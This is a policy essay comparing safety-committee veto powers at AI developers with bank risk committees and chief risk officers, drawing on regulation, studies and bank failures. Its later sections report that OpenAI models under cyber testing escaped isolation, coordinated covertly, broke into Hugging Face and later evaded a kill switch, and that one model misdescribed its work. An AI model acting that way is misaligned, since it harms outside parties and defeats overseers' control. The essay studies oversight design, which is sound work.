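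OpenAI promised the attorneys general a report on the PBC's mission at least once a year, but it had not published one when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in September. The group wants the first report to cover when the committee has used its authority, what resources it has, and whether its contractual rights would survive a sale of shares to the public.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

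Anthropic's policy gives its directors much less power. Executives report their decisions to the directors but do not need their approval for a release. Like any board, the directors could still order the chief executive to stop, but a majority would have to agree in time. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, choose some of its directors. This gives them influence over who could order a stop, but not the power to refuse a release themselves.

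In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks of companies including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were unclear on this point. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so a board committee with authority over its models would most naturally be a committee of Alphabet's directors. Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions about posts but has no authority over which models Meta trains.

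Any of the three companies may have an unpublished rule that lets a senior committee refuse a release. Such a rule gives outsiders less assurance than a published one, because the company could drop it without their knowledge. OpenAI's unpublished contract is a partial exception, since the company must send amendments to the California attorney general.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its fourth layer calls for each company to have a board committee that oversees the company's controls and makes sure management fixes any problems found. The accord does not expressly give this committee a veto over training or release.

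A committee charged with ensuring remediation might argue that it needs the power to hold back a model until the company has fixed a serious fault. But a company could just as easily meet the request with a committee that receives a list of faults, asks management for a timetable and checks progress at its next meeting, when the model could already be in use. OpenAI's SSC can already halt releases, so the accord's request falls short of what the company has promised. At a company with no such committee, meeting the request would create one that directors could later give a veto.

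The table places each arrangement on the scale of powers from the previous section.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the board body can do | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC, May 2024 | Management and the full board | Recommend | Right to be consulted |
| OpenAI's SSC, September 2024 | Management | Delay a release, perhaps only with the full board | Power to delay |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Chief executive or designee | SSC reviews; board may reverse | Oversight by the SSC; power to refuse for the board |
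| OpenAI's SSC under the October 2025 agreements | Management, subject to the SSC | Halt a release; power over training unclear | Power to refuse, binding on the company but probably open to override by the nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receive a report of the decision | Right to be informed, plus a board's ordinary powers |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | Unclear from their frameworks in 2025 | No clear power to refuse | Cannot be placed |
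| White House accord, September 2026 | Each company | Oversee and ensure remediation | Oversight |

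## What bank law gives risk committees and chief risk officers

Large banks have had to maintain risk committees and chief risk officers for more than a decade. Bank law entitles both to information, independence from the business and access to the board, and it usually protects the officer from dismissal. It does not require a bank to give either a veto.

### What had gone wrong by 2008

In February 2009 the British prime minister asked David Walker, a banker and former regulator, to review how UK banks were governed. Banks in the same markets and under the same rules had fared very differently in the crisis. Walker's *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (2009) concluded that only differences in how they were run could fully explain this.

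Walker blamed the behaviour of boards more than their organisation. Directors should hear a proposal from the executives, challenge it, decide, and then let the executives carry it out. On many boards, the challenge seemed to have been missing. Some boards may have treated risk oversight as a way to meet the regulator's capital requirements while limiting the bank's borrowing as little as possible. Audit committees were often responsible for risk as well, but they were already overloaded and mostly reviewed past accounts. The critical failures came from poor information, poor analytical tools and poor judgment about what market events meant for the bank.

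His main remedy was a separate risk committee, with a majority of non-executive directors, to advise the board. He wanted several non-executives at each major bank to commit at least 30 to 36 days a year. A chief risk officer, independent of the business units, would report to the committee as well as to the chief executive or chief financial officer. The bank would need the board's prior agreement to remove the officer. Royal Bank of Scotland, which the government had rescued in 2008, endorsed that protection.

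Walker also wrote that the chief risk officer should assess whether a product launch or the pricing of a deal fits the risk tolerance set by the committee and board, and "should be able to exercise a power of veto where necessary". The veto appears only in the discussion, not in the formal recommendation on chief risk officers, and Walker did not explain who, if anyone, could overrule the officer's veto. He came close to requiring affirmative approval in one other passage, where he wrote that a bank should delay or abandon a new product if its risk committee or board did not understand it or could not decide.

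Paul Moore, a former head of regulatory risk at the bank HBOS, and the barrister Peter Hamilton thought this was too weak. They wanted risk staff to report only to a dedicated non-executive director, not to executives. Walker replied that their proposal seemed to come from very specific circumstances. He thought that if executives ignored an officer's concerns, the officer should go to the chair of the risk committee or the board, and to the regulator only if the chair ignored them too. His system therefore relies mostly on directors listening to the officer.

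### The American rules

Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the 2008 financial crisis, requires the Federal Reserve to mandate risk committees at large bank holding companies. The Fed did this in Regulation YY, which also requires a chief risk officer. The requirements for companies with at least $100 billion in assets are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023). The text reproduced by CustomsMobile sets nearly identical duties for companies with at least $50 billion.

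The committee's only function must be risk management, and it must report directly to the board and meet at least quarterly. At least one member must have experience of managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The chair must be an independent director who has not worked for the company in the past three years and is not a close relative of a recent executive. The regulation does not require every member to meet these independence tests, so some members can be executives.

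The committee approves the company's risk management policies, so it can refuse a policy that would let traders take larger positions. The regulation does not require it to approve individual trades. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be approving the safety framework, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's safety committee has the power to refuse one.

The chief risk officer oversees the setting of risk limits across the company, monitors whether staff keep to them, and reports problems to the committee. The officer must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. The chief executive therefore cannot control everything the committee hears, though the officer still works for a chief executive who may want a deal to go through. At foreign banks, the US chief risk officer reports to the US risk committee and the bank's global chief risk officer, according to eCFR,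 the government's online regulations. The officer therefore does not have to report through the head of the US business.

Regulation YY also requires the company to pay the officer in a way consistent with assessing risk objectively. But it does not grant a power to refuse transactions or specify who may dismiss the officer.

The second gap matters less at banks that follow the heightened standards of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under these guidelines, adopted in 2014, the board or its risk committee approves the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive. Directors are also expected to question management and, when necessary, oppose its decisions. Private Banker International reported when the standards came in that the OCC can issue an order without a court hearing if a bank fails to produce or follow a plan to fix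 a violation.

These standards may soon cover far fewer banks. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion, which it expected to cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards Proposed Amendments* (2026). The OCC called the standards extremely prescriptive and wanted its examiners to spend more time on material financial risks and less on internal processes. It would keep the power to apply them to a smaller bank with highly complex or unusually risky operations. The OCC's standards would no longer require banks that dropped out to get board approval before dismissing a chief risk officer, though those banks could keep the rule voluntarily.

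Congress had already raised the general threshold for the Fed's wider set of large-bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, while letting the Fed apply them from $100 billion (Federal Register, 2026). But in July 2026, eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* still required risk committees at companies with $50 billion to $100 billion.

### Europe's partial exception

European Union law protects the chief risk officer more explicitly. Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to have a risk function that is independent of the business and has enough authority, resources and access to the board. Its head must be an independent senior manager who can go directly to the directors who oversee management. The bank cannot remove the head of risk without those directors' prior approval. An amending directive, which member states had to apply from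 January 2026, extends similar protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit.

Article 76 gives the risk committee an advisory role and leaves overall responsibility for risk with the full board. It neither requires nor forbids a veto. Under the European Banking Authority's (EBA) guidelines for banks and their supervisors, a bank may let its head of risk veto decisions taken below board level, such as a loan, an investment or the setting of a limit. If it does, it should specify what the veto covers, how staff can escalate or appeal a refusal, and how the board becomes involved. The EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) proposes wider changes to the guidelines but keeps a section on the head of risk.

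A bank that followed this guidance would have answered several questions that OpenAI's public documents leave open, including which decisions the veto covers. However, the EBA treats the veto as optional and expects a way to appeal it, so a head of risk with this power could bind a trading desk and perhaps the chief executive, but not the board.

The UK has kept similar protections and added personal accountability. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, a bank must get a regulator's approval before it appoints a chief risk officer. If the bank breaks a rule in the officer's area of responsibility, regulators can penalise the officer personally, provided they show the officer failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In July 2025 the government and regulators began consulting on ways to make the regime less burdensome.

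Personal accountability gives an officer a strong reason to object to a dangerous trade and to put the objection in writing, but not the right to stop the trade. It could also make officers too cautious, like committee members who fear blame for a disaster.

### One trade, from the desk to the board

Suppose a trading desk at a large US bank wants to buy $500 million of one company's bonds, but the bank has set a $400 million limit for that borrower. Risk staff, who don't work for the desk, should notice that the purchase would break the limit. Under a typical internal policy, they refuse the purchase or send it to someone authorized to grant an exception.

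The head of the desk appeals to the chief risk officer, who also says no. If the bank's policy lets only the chief risk officer or someone more senior raise the limit, this refusal binds the desk. The desk can't treat a slow reply as permission either, because the existing limit stays in force until someone changes it. Regulation YY makes the officer responsible for overseeing limits, but the bank decides in its own policy who can approve an exception.

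The desk then persuades the chief executive. The chief executive may be able to raise the $400 million limit over the officer's objection if executives set it, but has to ask the board if the board set it. In Walker's design, an executive committee, usually chaired by the chief executive or finance chief, makes daily risk decisions within limits that the board's risk committee sets and the full board confirms.

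The chief risk officer reports to the risk committee as well as the chief executive, so the officer can take the dispute to the committee. The committee can question the executives and refuse to approve a looser policy. But Regulation YY doesn't make that refusal final, so a majority of the full board can overrule the committee and allow the trade if it is legal.

That last condition can be the strongest obstacle. Federal rules limit how much the largest banks can have at stake with any one counterparty (Federal Register, *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies*, 2019). If the bonds would take the bank over that limit, neither the chief executive nor a unanimous board can approve them.

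If the desk buys the bonds without permission, the OCC's standards require the bank to have a process for telling managers, directors and the OCC, depending on how serious the breach is. Under the EBA's guidelines, risk staff compare the cost of selling or hedging the position with the cost of keeping it, and recommend what to do. The bank can usually still reverse the purchase, perhaps at a loss, unlike a developer that has published a model's weights.

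### How well the comparison fits AI developers

Walker recommended a separate risk committee only for banks and life insurers, and did not assess whether other businesses should have one. One of his reasons was that a bank's failure harms outsiders. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, while taxpayers had just taken on what looked like unlimited liability. This reason applies well to AI developers, whose owners' losses are limited in the same way.

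The comparison with banks is weaker on measurement. Banks express many of their limits in money and can check them every day. If a risk officer says a purchase would exceed a limit by $100 million, the trading desk will find that hard to dispute. Capability thresholds depend more on judgment, so an AI developer's executives have much more room to argue.

A defender of the comparison could reply that banks' risk measurements failed when they mattered most. Walker distinguished risks that banks could measure fairly reliably from those where past experience was a poor guide, such as a whole market suddenly drying up. He wanted risk committees largely for the second kind, and the dangers of a new AI model are of that kind too. This is a good argument for a committee that asks hard questions, but it is less helpful to a risk officer who has to justify a refusal without a number to point to.

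The decisions also differ in size. A bank makes thousands of trades, and its risk officer can refuse one without threatening the year's results. An AI developer releases only a few major models, and much of its revenue may depend on the next one. A release is therefore more like a large acquisition than a bond purchase. For acquisitions, Walker wanted the risk committee to make sure someone examined the risks and then advise the board, which would decide. The EBA's optional veto also covers only decisions made below board level. So even the bank rules closest to a veto would not cover a release important enough for the board to decide.

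Capital rules also support bank risk officers by making banks fund part of their lending and trading with their owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. A risky position can require more capital, so the business pays for the risk even if the officer never objects, and the bank has capital to absorb the loss if the officer approves a bad trade. US regulators proposed reducing the requirements in March 2026, according to American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, but did not propose abolishing them. AI developers have no equivalent requirement to hold capital against the damage a model might do. Their frameworks can make a dangerous model more expensive by requiring better safeguards, but spending on safeguards doesn't provide money to compensate people if those safeguards fail.

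The largest US banks also have government examiners who work with them year-round. Under its *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)*, the Federal Reserve can impose further limits on a company and act against unsafe practices. A risk officer's warning that the supervisor will object is therefore credible, even if the officer has no veto. AI developers have some outside oversight, such as California's fines and its attorney general's agreement with OpenAI, but neither puts examiners inside the company with a general power to inspect its work and order changes.

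An AI developer could copy the rest of the bank model without waiting for legislation. It could give a chief risk officer a direct line to a board committee, require the committee's consent before anyone dismisses the officer, and set the officer's pay so that it doesn't depend on a launch. The chief executive could then not get around a refusal by unilaterally dismissing the officer. But the officer would still need an explicit power to refuse, which bank law doesn't require. The officer would also have to use that power without the numerical limits, capital and examiners that support a bank's risk officer.

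## Whether stronger risk officers made banks safer

US banks with powerful risk officers fared better in the 2008 crisis than banks with weak ones. But banks that later created risk committees or appointed chief risk officers because the law required it did not become measurably safer. Almost none of this research covers anyone with a veto. The closest is a study of one European bank's mortgages, where requiring a risk manager's approval for riskier loans cut defaults by more than half.

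### Banks with strong risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007. They combined six facts about each bank into an index for every year from 1994 to 2009. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer held executive rank, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board committee that oversaw risk met more often than average, and whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance. In more than two-thirds of cases, none had.

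Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger mainly by tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7 per cent. From 1995 to 2010, banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had tail risk about a twentieth lower. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the reduction was 13.2 per cent. The average loss on a very bad day would therefore fall from 4.7 per cent to between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent, a useful but modest improvement. Banks with a high score before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

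Who the chief risk officer reports to may matter too. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared up to 372 US banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board, not to the chief executive, had smaller share price losses and higher returns on equity. But returns are a rough measure of safety, and some banks may have done better in this one crisis because they had avoided mortgages for reasons unrelated to who the risk officer reported to.

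Neither study recorded whether the officer could refuse a transaction. A chief risk officer with high pay and a direct line to the board probably has some real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but may have no formal power to stop anything. It is also unclear which part of the index accounts for the lower risk. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with better oversight. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure on its own was significantly associated with tail risk.

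### Caution or control?

A strong risk officer may be a sign that a bank's directors are cautious rather than the reason the bank is safe. Suppose the cautious directors of one bank hire a senior, well-paid risk officer and also keep the bank out of subprime mortgages, while the directors of a second bank do neither. When the mortgage market collapses, the first bank does better, but it would have done so even if its risk officer had done nothing.

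A simple comparison can also understate the benefit of a strong risk officer, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire someone to control them. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher scores at banks with less capital and bigger derivatives businesses, which may have been riskier to begin with.

Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences in culture, but not the effect of changes in a bank's attitude to risk. A new chief executive might promote the risk officer and cut risky lending in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also used an instrument, a variable that affects the strength of a bank's risk management but should affect its later losses in no other way. They used the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. Stronger risk management was still associated with lower tail risk.

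This settles the matter only if the "no other way" assumption holds, and that assumption is hard to defend completely. A 1999 law repealed some restrictions on what banks could do, and banks of similar size may have responded with similar new businesses as well as similar risk departments. Those businesses could have affected their losses years later. Ellul and Yerramilli claimed only that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the entire result, and thought both explanations mattered in practice.

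Their data also suggest that culture matters. Banks that had suffered unusually high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade and, on average, did not strengthen it more than other banks did.

### When the law required them

The Dodd-Frank Act offered a better test, because it forced some banks to adopt risk oversight they had not chosen. It initially required a risk committee at listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets, and also a chief risk officer at those with at least $50 billion. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared 14 large banks that had no risk committee when the law passed in 2010 with 38 that already had one. The same comparison for chief risk officers covered only four banks without one and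 19 with one.

Their main method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the requirement as:

(change in risk at banks forced to comply) − (change in risk at banks that already complied)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as calmer markets or new stress tests. Risk, measured by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day, fell sharply in both groups. Being forced to create a committee made no significant difference. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also found no effect when they compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

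There is only fragile evidence that being forced to appoint a CRO made banks riskier. Daily volatility at these banks appeared to be 0.4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, against a median of 1.7 per cent. But this result depends on four banks, and volatility had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had CROs, which left more room for it to fall afterwards. To use invented numbers, if volatility fell from 3.0 to 1.6 per cent at the banks that already had CROs and from 2.5 to 1.5 at the others, the formula would give −1.0 − (−1.4), an apparent increase of 0.4 points, although both groups became safer. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, the later published version, reported no evidence that either a committee or a CRO changed a bank's risk.

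Of the studies that look at whole banks, this one deals best with the problem of cautious banks choosing strong risk officers. But only 14 banks were forced to create committees, so the study could easily miss an improvement as small as the one Ellul and Yerramilli found. It also looks only at whether a bank had a committee or officer, whereas their index measured how senior, well paid and experienced those people were. Both results could be right if merely having a committee or officer has little effect.

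Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found a similar pattern between 2003 and 2018. Banks that created a committee only after Dodd-Frank showed no fall in risk. Banks that had chosen to create one earlier had lower tail risk, although their shares were more volatile from day to day. The link with expertise was stronger. Going from a committee with no risk experts to one where half the members were experts was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25 per cent of a bank's assets, against an average of about 0.5 per cent. But this result applies only to committees that banks created voluntarily. The original problem therefore remains, because directors who recruit experts to a committee they didn't need to have probably care about risk already.

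Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees, 14 of them at banks, and concluded that the committees were not rubber stamps. The chairs spoke to the CRO regularly and sought out information themselves. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, they rated how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy at 1.7 on average. Chairs are unlikely to tell a researcher that their committee is a rubber stamp, though the low score could also mean that managers settled disagreements before the meeting. The committees spent more than half of their meeting time on regulatory matters. The charters that Stulz and colleagues reviewed allowed the committees to oversee risk but not to manage it.

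*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argued that chief risk officers made matters worse by encouraging banks to buy more of the new and complex derivatives that later proved dangerous. Many of these officers saw their job as getting the highest return for a given amount of risk, which made derivatives attractive. According to the University of Toronto, Pernell also suggested that other managers relaxed because they thought someone else was now handling risk. A committee with a veto could similarly lead AI researchers to test a model less carefully, if they assume the committee will catch whatever they miss.

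### A required approval

The closest evidence on a veto comes from a study of individual loans. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, analysed 75,000 mortgage applications at a bank where loan officers could approve safer loans themselves but needed a risk manager's affirmative approval for riskier ones. The bank separated the two groups at a sharp threshold based on hard information.

Two applications just either side of the threshold are almost equally risky, but only one needs a risk manager's agreement. If the loans that needed it default much less often, the risk manager's involvement is the most likely reason. The bank also moved the threshold during the period, so Berg could check what happened to loans that would previously have fallen on the other side. Involving risk managers reduced default rates by more than 50 per cent.

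This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the comparisons between banks, because cautious directors would have affected loans on both sides of the threshold. The result is also large, and incentives probably explain much of it. The major European bank that Berg studied from 2008 to 2011 rewarded loan officers for lending volume and gave risk managers the opposing task of limiting risk.

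The risk managers may not have refused many loans. In slides for a 2014 talk in Chicago, Berg compared them to the devil's advocate, the official who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The advocate knew no more than anyone else and candidates rarely failed, but his presence alone made their supporters behave. Loan officers who know that a sceptical colleague must agree may collect better documents or not submit weak applications. If so, counting refusals would greatly understate the effect of requiring approval.

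### Lehman Brothers, HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank

Official inquiries into failed banks give more detail about what risk officers could and couldn't do, but nobody can test whether a veto would have changed what happened.

The US investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 after buying large amounts of property and other assets that it could not sell quickly. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reported in 2010 that its executives had treated risk limits as flexible. They raised the firm-wide limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion for 2007, exceeded it later that year and raised it again. They also left some of the riskiest holdings out of the stress tests. The chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, favoured more caution but had little influence over the biggest deals, and in 2007 the firm replaced her with its former finance chief.

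Of the three cases, a veto had the best chance of helping at Lehman. If the bank had needed the CRO's consent to raise the limit, and the chief executive had not been able to replace her, the executives would have had to slow down or take the dispute to the board. But the directors told Valukas that they had supported the growth strategy, so a veto that the board could override might only have delayed the increase. The veto would also have had to come early, because by late 2007 Lehman already owned the assets that led to its collapse. Refusing further purchases then would have reduced its losses but might not have saved it.

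HBOS, a British bank, is a less straightforward case. It dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, in 2004. Moore said he was dismissed for warning that the bank's sales culture was out of control. The bank denied this, and an investigation by its auditor, KPMG, did not support his claim. His successor came from the sales side. HBOS needed a rescue in 2008.

Even if Moore had vetoed every aggressive sales campaign at HBOS, most of the loans behind its largest losses would have been unaffected. His job was mainly to make sure the bank followed the rules on matters such as how it sold products to the public, while the largest losses came from lending to companies, much of it on commercial property. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards put those losses at £25 billion in its 2013 report, about a fifth of the corporate loan book.

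A veto held by the group's most senior risk officer would have covered more. However, the Commission found that successive holders of that post lacked experience in managing risk and hoped to advance their careers elsewhere in the bank. They had little reason to oppose divisions they might soon want to join. Many of the loans might also have looked acceptable one at a time, because the danger was how many depended on the same property market. Someone would have needed the power to refuse growth in the total amount of such lending.

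Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed in March 2023 when customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review found that the bank had gone about eight months without a chief risk officer in 2022. That spring, the bank's models showed that rising rates could cost it more than its own limit allowed. Management responded by assuming that customers would keep their deposits for longer, which lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds the bank held.

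A blocking veto would not have stopped the new assumption, because the CRO post was vacant and nobody was there to object. A rule requiring the CRO's affirmative approval would have held it up, and the bank would have remained visibly over its limit until it reduced the risk or the directors granted an exception. But the bank had bought many of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it did have a CRO. Filling the post would not have guaranteed better risk control. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan had both a CRO and a risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012.

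### From banks to AI developers

The bank-wide studies are weak evidence for or against vetoes because they don't record who could block which decisions. But their null results count against proposals that would only require an AI developer to have a risk committee or a chief risk officer. The committee described in the White House accord is close to what Dodd-Frank required of banks, so there is little reason to expect better results from it unless companies add expertise or powers that the accord leaves out.

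Berg's result is the best evidence for giving someone the authority to refuse, but releasing an AI model is very different from approving a mortgage. The bank made the same kind of decision thousands of times and could see which borrowers defaulted, so its risk managers could learn from their mistakes. A developer has far fewer releases to learn from, and if its committee refuses one, nobody will find out whether the model would have caused a disaster.

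The opposing incentives are easier to copy. The risk managers in Berg's study did not share the loan officers' goal of lending more. OpenAI's safety committee is less like those risk managers than its formal independence suggests, because the company's two boards overlap, and a clearer veto would not change that.

Halving defaults also doesn't show that the bank was better off. A risk manager could eliminate defaults by rejecting every application, but the bank would then have no mortgage business. To know whether the required approval was worthwhile, the bank would also have to count the profit it missed on good loans that it rejected or that borrowers never applied for, and the time its staff spent on the extra review.

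## Which decisions a safety veto should cover

The bank in Berg's mortgage study required a risk manager's agreement only for its riskier loans. An AI developer would also have to choose which decisions need the committee's agreement, because part-time directors can't approve everything its researchers do. The common choice is to cover releases. OpenAI's agreement with California mentions only the power to stop a release, and a release is fairly easy to define because it depends on whether outsiders can use the model. But in July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's systems, and a veto that covered only releases would not have applied.

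### Eight candidate decisions

A developer makes at least eight kinds of decision that a committee could veto. The comparison below is approximate, because companies work differently and publish little about their routines.

| Decision | Can the company reverse it? | What the company knows at that point | Cost of stopping | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Yes, but it can't recover the money | The plan and results from smaller models; nothing about the model itself | Low before it reserves chips, high afterwards | Perhaps a few times a year |
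| Scaling up a run | Yes, by returning to a checkpoint | Tests of the checkpoints so far | Delay and idle chips | Perhaps several times per run |
| Giving a model tools or network access in training | It can remove the access but not undo damage outside | The model's past behaviour and how well the company has isolated it | Low for one task, high across all research | Possibly every day |
| Internal deployment | Yes, except for leaks and damage | Tests of a nearly finished model | Staff lose a useful tool and research slows | Every major model and many minor versions |
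| Release | Mostly, if the model runs on the company's own servers | Full test results and experience of internal use | Lost revenue and perhaps a lost lead | Every few months |
| Publishing weights | No | The same, but not how others will modify the model | Fewer users and less goodwill | Rare at some developers, routine at others |
| Weakening a safeguard | Yes, unless someone exploits the gap first | How the safeguard has performed | Usually low | Often, in small steps |
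| Changing the safety framework | Yes, but models approved under weaker rules may already be in use | Experience with the existing rules | Usually low | About once a year or more |

If reversibility is the main criterion, the case for a veto is strongest for publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall them. But a decision that the company can reverse may still cause permanent harm. For example, cutting off a model's internet access doesn't restore data that the model has already deleted from someone else's server.

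A board committee could properly study the rarer decisions, such as launches and policy revisions. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reported that David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years at OpenAI, which he left in 2026. That is about one launch every three and a half months. Anthropic has revised its policy about every four months. Decisions about tools in training are far too frequent for directors to consider one at a time.

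### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. At least one of the models was unreleased, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures. From 12 May, AI agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed this that month but didn't understand its significance. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face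 came later that month, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

A veto over starting a large training run would have applied before any of this happened. The committee could have demanded better isolation, but it would have had no particular reason to doubt what engineers told it. A veto over scaling up would have mattered only if OpenAI had enlarged a run in those weeks, and the timeline doesn't record it doing so.

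A veto over network access seems more promising, but the models got internet access by exploiting a flaw, without anyone at OpenAI deciding to grant it. The committee would have seen only the earlier decision to let the models run code, along with an assurance that they couldn't reach the internet. A veto over internal deployment probably wouldn't have applied either, because OpenAI treats this kind of testing as research. OpenAI was not considering release or publication of the weights.

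A veto over weakening safeguards might have helped, depending on its wording. OpenAI has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they did not run on these evaluations. Before the incident, the company had concentrated monitoring on internal deployments and its largest reinforcement learning runs, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). So nobody had to switch the monitors off. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections from models while it experiments with them. A veto over removing protections would miss the ones that a company never applied. A better rule would require the committee's agreement before anyone runs a highly capable model without the standard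 safeguards.

A committee with a veto over the safety framework could have closed the gap in advance. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, the month the agents began exchanging messages. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework applies largely to externally deployed models. Directors who had to approve it could have asked what protected outsiders during testing. But they would have been reviewing a policy and might never have heard about this particular test.

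The decisions to continue work after 27 June and to resume it on 7 July most deserved a committee's attention. Staff had evidence of a problem by then, and stopping would have delayed some tests. The list should therefore include a ninth decision, whether to continue or resume work after a serious safety failure.

The trigger for this veto should be an event, such as a model gaining access that nobody gave it. If the trigger had been a judgment by staff that the work should stop, the committee would have heard nothing on 27 June, because staff judged that it should continue. An event-based trigger still depends on someone recognising the event, and nobody did in May. Directors might also have given permission to resume, especially if engineers had told them that the patch solved the problem.

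### What OpenAI stopped afterwards, and who decided

OpenAI paused several kinds of work over the next two months. Immediately after the incident, it stopped its most advanced models from generating output in research systems where they could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It then allowed projects to restart one by one. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, although Astra had played no part in the attack.

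On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It was also holding back its largest planned run while it tried smaller ones and checked its safeguards. Not For Private Gain reported that the largest run restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI halted training for a second time in September, after a model gained limited internet access during a run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had also failed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

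During the September halt, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or describe its work to them well enough (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up when a task became difficult.

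OpenAI's statements of 7 and 18 August describe what "we" decided, without naming who decided or mentioning the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Jain gave the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but CBS News did not report who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee would normally have made it, though that is only an inference. The SSC may have approved, advised on or demanded some of these steps in private. Kolter described two formal delays in court, but he testified in May, before any of these steps, so those delays were separate.

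Only one of these six decisions, the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, concerned a release. The other five affected training, testing or internal work. If the SSC's power covers only releases, executives could lawfully have refused to take any of those five steps, whatever the committee thought.

The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's executives will sometimes stop at considerable expense. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that the new monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models used to generate output. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes a November essay in which the company said the September pause had significantly hurt its competitive position. But these pauses followed a public attack on another company and a second escape, so they don't show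 what executives would do about a less obvious warning, when a committee's power would matter most.

OpenAI has since added more checks before release. In September it called for safety documentation before reinforcement learning runs continue, and included guidelines on safeguards, operations and investigating incidents. By November it had a central system, Control Room, that could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, according to The Insider, which did not report who approves it.

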